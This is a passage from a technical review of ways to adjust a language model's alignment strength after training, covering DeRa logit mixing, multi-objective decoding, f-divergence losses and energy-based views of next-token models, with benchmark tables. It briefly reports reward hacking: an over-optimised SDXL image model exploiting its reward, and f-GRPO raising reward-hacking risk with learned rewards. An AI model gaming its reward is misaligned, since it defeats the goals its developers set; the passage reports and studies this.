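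In a later experiment, DeRa produced a better model than retraining did, so the mixture was useful directly but was a poor forecast of what retraining would achieve. Zhu and colleagues aligned Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at β = 0.01 and then applied DeRa at λ = 2, which should imitate β = 0.005. This raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 45.5% to 58.0%, but a model they trained at β = 0.005 with the same learning rate scored only 46.7%. A likely reason is that a DPO run of fixed length does not get close to the theoretical optimum, so halving β changes the trained model much less than the formula implies.

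The same setting raised Llama 3.1 8B from 26.2% to 36.3% on Arena-Hard, but it made two smaller models worse on most measures. Those two models have identical AlpacaEval scores to two decimal places, so at least one pair of scores is probably a copying error.

### Costs, and averaging weights instead

DeRa runs two models for every token, which doubles the computation and memory needed to generate text. It also needs the logits of both models over the same vocabulary, so it works with open models released in both base and chat versions, but not with a model that users can reach only through a chat window. At high λ, the text becomes incoherent. A low λ weakens the model's refusals along with everything else it learned from preference training.

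To save compute, one can instead average the two models' weights, using λ and 1 − λ as before, and run the single resulting model. Liu and colleagues tried this on Zephyr and found that it worked, but less well than mixing logits.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) helps explain the difference. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging weights generally does not average logits. The two are equivalent if the models differ only in a final linear layer. Shi and colleagues prove that in some other cases, no average of the weights gives the best policy.

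Their own method, multi-objective decoding, mixes the logits of several models, each aligned to a different reward. If the mixing weights add up to one, the mixture approximates a model trained on the weighted sum of the rewards. DeRa is the special case in which one model is the reference, because the reference model is optimal for a reward of zero. Liu and colleagues had derived the formula for several rewards in an appendix but had not tested it.

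Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. When the three goals counted equally, mixing the models' logits gave 12.8% more reward than averaging their parameters. Training a new model on a combined reward still gave a better balance between harmlessness and humor. Mixing logits also works for models of different sizes that share a tokenizer, while averaging parameters requires the same architecture. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. The mixture scored 45.12 on a coding benchmark, compared with 41.68 for the coding model alone, and produced less toxic text.

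They also prove a bound on how much imperfect training can worsen the result. If each model's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimum, and the KL divergence from the reference model to each trained or optimal policy is at most C, the exact mixture falls short of the best result by at most 2e^C · L. This bound is useful for models that stay close to the reference model, but at C = 5 it is almost 300 times L.

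### Training the mixture into one model

Zhu and colleagues avoid the doubled computation by training a single model to reproduce DeRa's next-token probabilities. Their reference model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that tends to produce long reasoning. Their aligned model was DeepScaleR, which other developers had trained from the reference model using 3,800 A100 hours of reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR's reasoning is better and shorter. Training the single model took only 200 steps. AIME, in the table below, is a mathematics competition for American high school students.

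| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | – |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17.42% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 33.86% |
| Mixture, λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37.48% |
| Mixture, λ = 2 | 37.50 | 28.33 | 84.98 | 42.11% |
| Mixture, λ = 10 | 29.58 | 25.00 | 81.58 | 50.83% |
| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.17 | 25.00 | 81.35 | 54.63% |

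Zhu and colleagues emphasize the last row, where token use falls by 54.63% without loss of performance. That roughly holds against the reference model, but DeepScaleR is more accurate on all three benchmarks. The result at λ = 1.5 is more impressive because it matches or beats DeepScaleR's accuracy with fewer tokens. A second repetition reduced token use by 60.48%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 14.58.

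For users who want to adjust λ after training, they also built a version that adds one trainable layer at the bottom of the network. The model processes each input with and without this layer and mixes the two sets of logits. It therefore needs only one set of weights, but must still store two sets of intermediate results. When the layer had been trained to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer with little thinking, a negative λ made the model think more, and its accuracy on the three benchmarks rose by nearly 4% on average.

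### Tests on reasoning models in 2026

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, tried extrapolation on larger reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training changes few tokens, and replacing around 10% of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. They therefore extrapolated only where training had made the sampled token less likely.

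Huang and colleagues used the equivalent of λ = 1.1. When they intervened on 5.2% of tokens, DAPO-32B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 52.50% to 55.31%. Intervening on 20% gave 55.10%, so the additional changes did not help. DAPO trains without a KL penalty, so there is no β for λ to rescale, and DeRa's identity doesn't justify this use. Huang and colleagues offer a separate argument based on a simplified model of training.

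Hamidieh and colleagues tested the theory more directly by checking whether mixtures match models trained on the combined reward. They trained one copy of the small model Qwen3-0.6B to answer mathematics problems correctly and another to control the length of its answers. The mixtures came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of models trained on both rewards, and within 15 tokens of their average answer length.

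Their other experiments suggest that how closely a mixture matches a trained model depends on the alignment method. They mixed models trained on rewards such as readability and formality, and compared the mixtures with models trained on 32 combinations of these rewards. With on-policy reinforcement learning, the mixture was closer to the trained model than the reference model was in all 32 cases. With offline DPO, this was true in only 13, although the mixtures earned similar rewards. Zephyr and the Qwen model for which DeRa's forecasts were poor were also trained with DPO on fixed data.

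Researchers also use DeRa's formula as a training target when a student model learns from a teacher on the student's own responses. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) adds a factor λ that scales how far the teacher departs from a reference model. With λ below 1, the student ends up between the reference model and a student trained the ordinary way. With λ above 1, the student sometimes outperforms the teacher. *D²-OPD* (2026) builds on the same target.

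### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They have no vocabulary to sum over, so *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) adapts DeRa to continuous values. At each step, the reference and aligned models each predict a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for the slightly cleaner image. The geometric mixture of two Gaussians is also a Gaussian, and when both have the same variance, its mean is (1 − λ) · μ_ref + λ · μ_aligned. Applying this at every step is an approximation for the same reason that DeRa's per-token rule is.

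The researchers aligned the image model SDXL at six strengths from β = 500 to β = 10,000 and used DeRaDiff to predict each from the others. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error on PickScore, which estimates how much people will like an image, was 0.15% of the average score. This low error is less impressive because the scores hardly vary. From β = 2,000 to β = 10,000, the real score fell only about 0.2%, from 0.2313 to 0.2308. DeRaDiff is more convincing on large differences. Starting from the model trained at β = 2,000, it correctly predicted that β = 500 would be much worse, although it predicted a score of 0.2243 and the real one was 0.2273.

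The method also worked for reducing alignment strength. The model trained at β = 500 had started to exploit its reward, and setting λ to 0.25 largely restored the detail and style of images from the model trained at β = 2,000. A developer who has set β too low can therefore often correct the mistake without another training run, which takes about 336 GPU hours for SDXL.

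## Other divergences and losses, and what next-token models can represent

DeRa's formula depends on the KL penalty. A different penalty would change both the form of the optimal policy and the rule for adjusting the penalty's strength. Blondel had studied alternatives to this penalty for years before the alignment papers, but he did so to design loss functions.

The two subjects meet in the softmax function. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum, but it is also the solution to an optimization problem. Among all distributions p over the options, it gives the one that maximizes

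Σ p_j θ_j − Σ p_j log p_j,

where θ_j is the score of option j. The first part is the average score. The second, including its minus sign, is the entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. Suppose that two options score 1 and 0. Always choosing the better one gives a total of 1, and splitting evenly gives 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. Softmax chooses the better option 73% of the time, for a total of 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, the highest possible. This is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and a reference model that treats all options equally, apart from a constant.

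### Fenchel-Young losses

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, replaced the entropy term with a general penalty Ω(p). The prediction p̂(θ) is then the distribution that maximizes ⟨p, θ⟩ − Ω(p), where ⟨p, θ⟩ is the average score. Every penalty has a matching loss:

L(θ, y) = max_p [⟨p, θ⟩ − Ω(p)] − [⟨y, θ⟩ − Ω(y)].

Here y is the target, usually the distribution that puts all its probability on the correct option. The loss measures how far the target falls short of the best achievable trade-off, so it is never negative. If Ω is strictly convex, the loss is zero only when the prediction equals the target, and its gradient with respect to the scores is

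∇L = p̂(θ) − y,

or prediction minus target. If the scores are 1 and 0 but the second option is correct, softmax predicts (0.73, 0.27) and the gradient is (0.73, −0.73). A training step therefore lowers the first score and raises the second. The loss is also convex in the scores, although not in the weights of a neural network that produces them.

With the entropy penalty, this recipe gives cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. With Ω(p) = ½Σp_j², it gives the sparsemax loss, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016. For scores of 1 and 0, sparsemax gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 100%. The sparsemax loss therefore reaches zero once the correct option's score leads by 1, while cross-entropy keeps falling however large the lead gets. The SLiC and DPO losses differ in the same way, and the DPO loss is cross-entropy for two options that score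 βm and 0.

### Losses built from f-divergences

Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, used a whole family of divergences as the penalty. The initial idea was Blondel's. An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

D_f(p, q) = Σ q_j f(p_j/q_j),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence, and f(u) = ½(u² − 1) gives the chi-square divergence. A parameter α connects the two, with KL at α = 1 and chi-square at α = 2.

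The reference weights q can encode prior knowledge, such as how common each class is. If they add up to one and all the scores are equal, the prediction is q. Setting every weight to 1 recovers cross-entropy and sparsemax.

For KL, the best distribution has a simple formula. For other divergences, Roulet and colleagues show that

p_j = q_j · g(max(θ_j − τ, f′(0))),

where g is the inverse of the derivative f′, and the threshold τ has to make the probabilities add up to one. They find τ by bisection. The algorithm starts with a lower and an upper bound, tries the midpoint, and raises τ if the probabilities add up to more than one or lowers it if they add up to less. Each step halves the interval, so 20 steps narrow it by a factor of about a million. The calculation runs in parallel for many inputs and added almost nothing to the running time of a small image classifier.

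The slope of f at zero determines whether an option can have exactly zero probability. For KL the slope is minus infinity, so moving a tiny amount of probability onto an unused option always reduces the penalty by more than it costs in score. For chi-square the slope is finite, and options that score below τ get nothing. With all weights equal to 1, three scores give these probabilities:

| Score | KL (softmax) | α = 1.5 | Chi-square |
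|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 67.1% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 33.1% | 32.4% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 0.5% | 0% |

### Results on images and text

Roulet and colleagues first trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They also trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly. These results come from the first version of the paper, from January 2025:

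| Divergence | ImageNet accuracy | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL (cross-entropy) | 76.87% | 48.66% |
| α = 1.5 | 77.56% | 48.70% |
| Chi-square | 76.06% | 46.75% |
| Squared Hellinger | 72.81% | – |
| Jensen-Shannon | 72.24% | – |

On ImageNet, α = 1.5 was the best of eleven values of α between 1 and 2, and it gained 0.69 points without any change to the training settings. The gain in pre-training was 0.04 points, too small to count as an improvement. The new losses, from the Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger divergences, did much worse on ImageNet. This may be partly because the settings already worked well for cross-entropy. Learning the reference weights from data in pre-training did not help.

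The new losses did better in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a 250-million-parameter T5 model, which others had pre-trained with cross-entropy, to summarize news articles. Some runs trained it on reference summaries, and others on the next-token probabilities of an 800-million-parameter teacher model. In both setups, the chi-square and α = 1.5 losses beat cross-entropy on ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with the reference. The test was narrow, with one small model, one dataset and a crude measure of quality.

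Models trained with these losses generated text just as well with ordinary softmax as with the matching replacement, which in theory they should use. Developers can therefore try the losses without changing the software that runs the model. The result also means that the benefit came from training, not from the exact zeros at generation time.

### Other divergences in alignment

These losses apply to one token at a time, before preference training begins. Replacing KL in alignment itself means changing how the objective treats whole responses. KL can be replaced in two places, the penalty that defines the best policy and the measure of how far the trained policy is from that policy.

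Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, changed the divergence minimized between the policy and its target distribution. Roulet and colleagues cite this work as a generalization of RLHF's KL penalty, but its experiments with rewards keep the usual target, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. RLHF moves the policy toward this target by minimizing the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ target). Go and colleagues derived a training rule for any f-divergence, which uses −f′(π(y)/target(y)) as the reward for each response y that the policy generates.

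If the policy could match the target exactly, every divergence would have the same optimum. The choice of divergence matters because real policies fall short of the target in different ways. Reverse KL heavily penalizes responses that are very unlikely under the target, so the policy concentrates on a few safe ones. Forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, gives very large rewards to responses that the policy produces too rarely. This encourages variety, but a few rare samples can dominate an update.

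The researchers compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, including writing positive text, using a particular word and reducing bias. They mostly used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Reverse KL generally satisfied the preference best but gave the least varied text, and forward KL did the opposite. Jensen-Shannon offered a good balance between the two in every comparison of this kind, although no divergence was best on every task. On the task of including a particular word, training with forward KL left the model further from the target than training with the other divergences did, even when the distance was measured by forward KL. Forward KL also lagged when the policy had the same architecture as the target, so limited capacity was not the only cause. The differences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small.

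The Jensen-Shannon divergence gave the worst loss on ImageNet but was a good default for alignment. These results are compatible because the divergence affects how scores become probabilities in the ImageNet loss, while in alignment it only measures the distance to a fixed target.

Changing the penalty itself is also possible with direct preference methods. As Roulet and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues extended DPO to other f-divergences in 2024. The formula for the best distribution makes it clear how this can work. With a penalty of strength β, solving for the reward gives

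r(x, y) = β f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ(x),

and τ(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between two responses just as log Z does in DPO. Chi-square causes a difficulty. All responses below the threshold have zero probability, whether their reward is slightly too low or far too low, so the policy no longer determines their rewards. Roulet and colleagues' theorem covers divergences that produce exact zeros, which Wang and colleagues' theorem did not.

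In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a policy on batches of its own responses to separate those with above-average reward from those with below-average reward. The f-divergence measures this separation rather than the policy's distance from the reference model. f-GRPO did better than ordinary GRPO on mathematical reasoning. The researchers prove that, under idealized conditions, repeated rounds move the policy toward the highest-reward responses. This is desirable when a program checks the answers, but it makes reward hacking more likely when the reward comes from a learned model. For learned rewards, they add a loss on fixed preference pairs, which reduced reward hacking in safety training.

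*f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) describes losses whose gradients match those of a chosen f-divergence when training is on-policy, meaning that the current policy wrote the responses. In off-policy training, where another model wrote them, the gradients no longer match, but the loss still has the same minimum.

### Realignment with a chi-square penalty

What would DeRa's formula look like with a chi-square penalty? The answer below is a calculation from the formulas above, not a published finding. As long as no probability would turn negative, the optimal policy at strength β is

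π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · [1 + (r(x, y) − r̄(x))/β],

where r̄(x) is the reference model's average reward on the prompt. The reward now adds to the factor in brackets, where with KL it appeared in an exponent. Replacing β with β/λ multiplies the term (r − r̄)/β by λ, which gives

π_{β/λ} = λ · π_β + (1 − λ) · π_ref.

This is an ordinary weighted average of probabilities, or arithmetic mixture, where KL gives a geometric one. Take the earlier example of two options, with a reference model that gives them 80% and 20% and an aligned model that gives them 50% each. The probability of the first option is:

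| λ | KL penalty | Chi-square penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 65% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0% |

The match at λ = 2 is a coincidence of these numbers. At λ = 3 the average would be 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.1. Probabilities can't be negative, so the first option gets exactly zero, whereas with KL it would keep some probability at any λ.

For λ between 0 and 1, the arithmetic mixture would also be easy to sample exactly, by picking the aligned model with probability λ and the reference model otherwise, then letting the chosen model write the whole response. This would avoid both DeRa's per-token error and the need to run two models at once. But it would imitate retraining only if the aligned model had been trained with a chi-square penalty, and existing models mostly use KL. Above λ = 1, this method fails because the reference model's weight is negative. A network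 with a softmax output also can't give any response exactly zero probability, so it could only approximate the optimum there.

### Every whole-response model has a next-token form

With either penalty, the optimum is a distribution over complete responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time without seeing what comes next. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues, including Liu and Roulet, examine whether that is a real limitation (2025, accepted by ICML in 2026).

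An energy-based model gives each complete response a score R(x, y) and sets its probability to exp(R(x, y)) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all responses. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has this form, with R = r/β + log π_ref. Sampling from such a model is slow. RLHF can therefore be seen as an attempt to copy an energy-based model into an autoregressive one that generates text quickly.

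Blondel had studied both sides of this connection before. In 2018 he and Arthur Mensch studied smoothed dynamic programming, which uses the same kind of recursion as the new paper. *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Llinares-Lopez and colleagues, 2022) extended his earlier losses to training energy-based models.

The new paper gives an exact conversion. Write the total score as a sum of immediate scores r(s, a), where s is the text so far and a is the next token. If the reward only arrives at the end, all of it goes to the last token. The logits q of the equivalent autoregressive model are

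q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s, a), with V(s, a) = log Σ_b exp(q(s followed by a, b)).

The sum runs over every token b that could come after a, and V is zero when a ends the response. V is a smoothed maximum of what the model can still achieve after choosing a. The calculation works backward from the ends of the responses. Applying softmax to the resulting logits reproduces the energy-based model exactly. Blondel and colleagues derive this recursion, known in reinforcement learning as the soft Bellman equation, from the chain rule of probability.

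For example, suppose the possible responses are A, BC and BD, where A scores 1, B scores 0, C adds 3 and D adds nothing. Immediate scores alone would give B a 27% chance. But the model looks ahead because its logits also include V, the value of what can follow. V after B is log(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05, so the logits are 1 for A and 3.05 for B, and B's chance rises to 89%.

The recursion also shows that DeRa omits V, since its mixed log-probabilities are only the immediate scores r(s, a) of the geometric mixture. In the earlier example with responses AC, BD and BE, V at λ = 2 is 0 after A and log 1.36 after B, which accounts for the missing 36%.

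### Representing the future and learning to

Converting an autoregressive model into an energy-based one takes little compute, but the reverse takes time that grows exponentially with response length, because the recursion has to visit every possible continuation. Training can avoid this calculation. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model reach the same minimum loss on the same examples if each can represent any function. A next-token model that reaches this minimum has learned the correct V without using the recursion.

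Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that a model trained on next-token prediction may never learn to plan, because it always sees the correct earlier tokens during training. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective itself does not prevent planning, and that failures must come from the difficulty of minimizing it. This is a fair reply to the claim that next-token models can't plan in principle, but it doesn't make failures in practice any less likely.

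They also bound the error when the logits are only approximately right. The KL divergence between the two models is at most twice the maximum response length times the largest error in any logit. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 20 nats, which is very loose. A single badly wrong logit would also raise the bound, even in a context the model almost never reaches.

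In the experiments, Blondel and colleagues used synthetic language models small enough to compute the sum over all responses exactly. They trained an energy-based transformer with access to the whole response and an autoregressive one with access only to earlier tokens. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. Applying the recursion to the energy-based model's scores also gave logits close to those the autoregressive model had learned. This confirms the theory where exact calculation is possible, but results may differ on problems that require long planning.

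None of this establishes that a transformer of a given size can represent the required logits, or that training would find them. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that some transformer can approximate them as closely as desired, but the vectors it uses to represent tokens, called embeddings, need more dimensions as the vocabulary grows. Real models use embeddings with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

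The logits may also be harder to learn than the scores. A reward model only has to judge a finished response, while the policy has to estimate the value of every possible continuation from the text so far. Swamy and colleagues give a similar explanation for the advantage of online training, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Blondel and colleagues leave to future work a formal comparison of the two learning problems and the question of how much a model gains by writing out its thinking before it answers.
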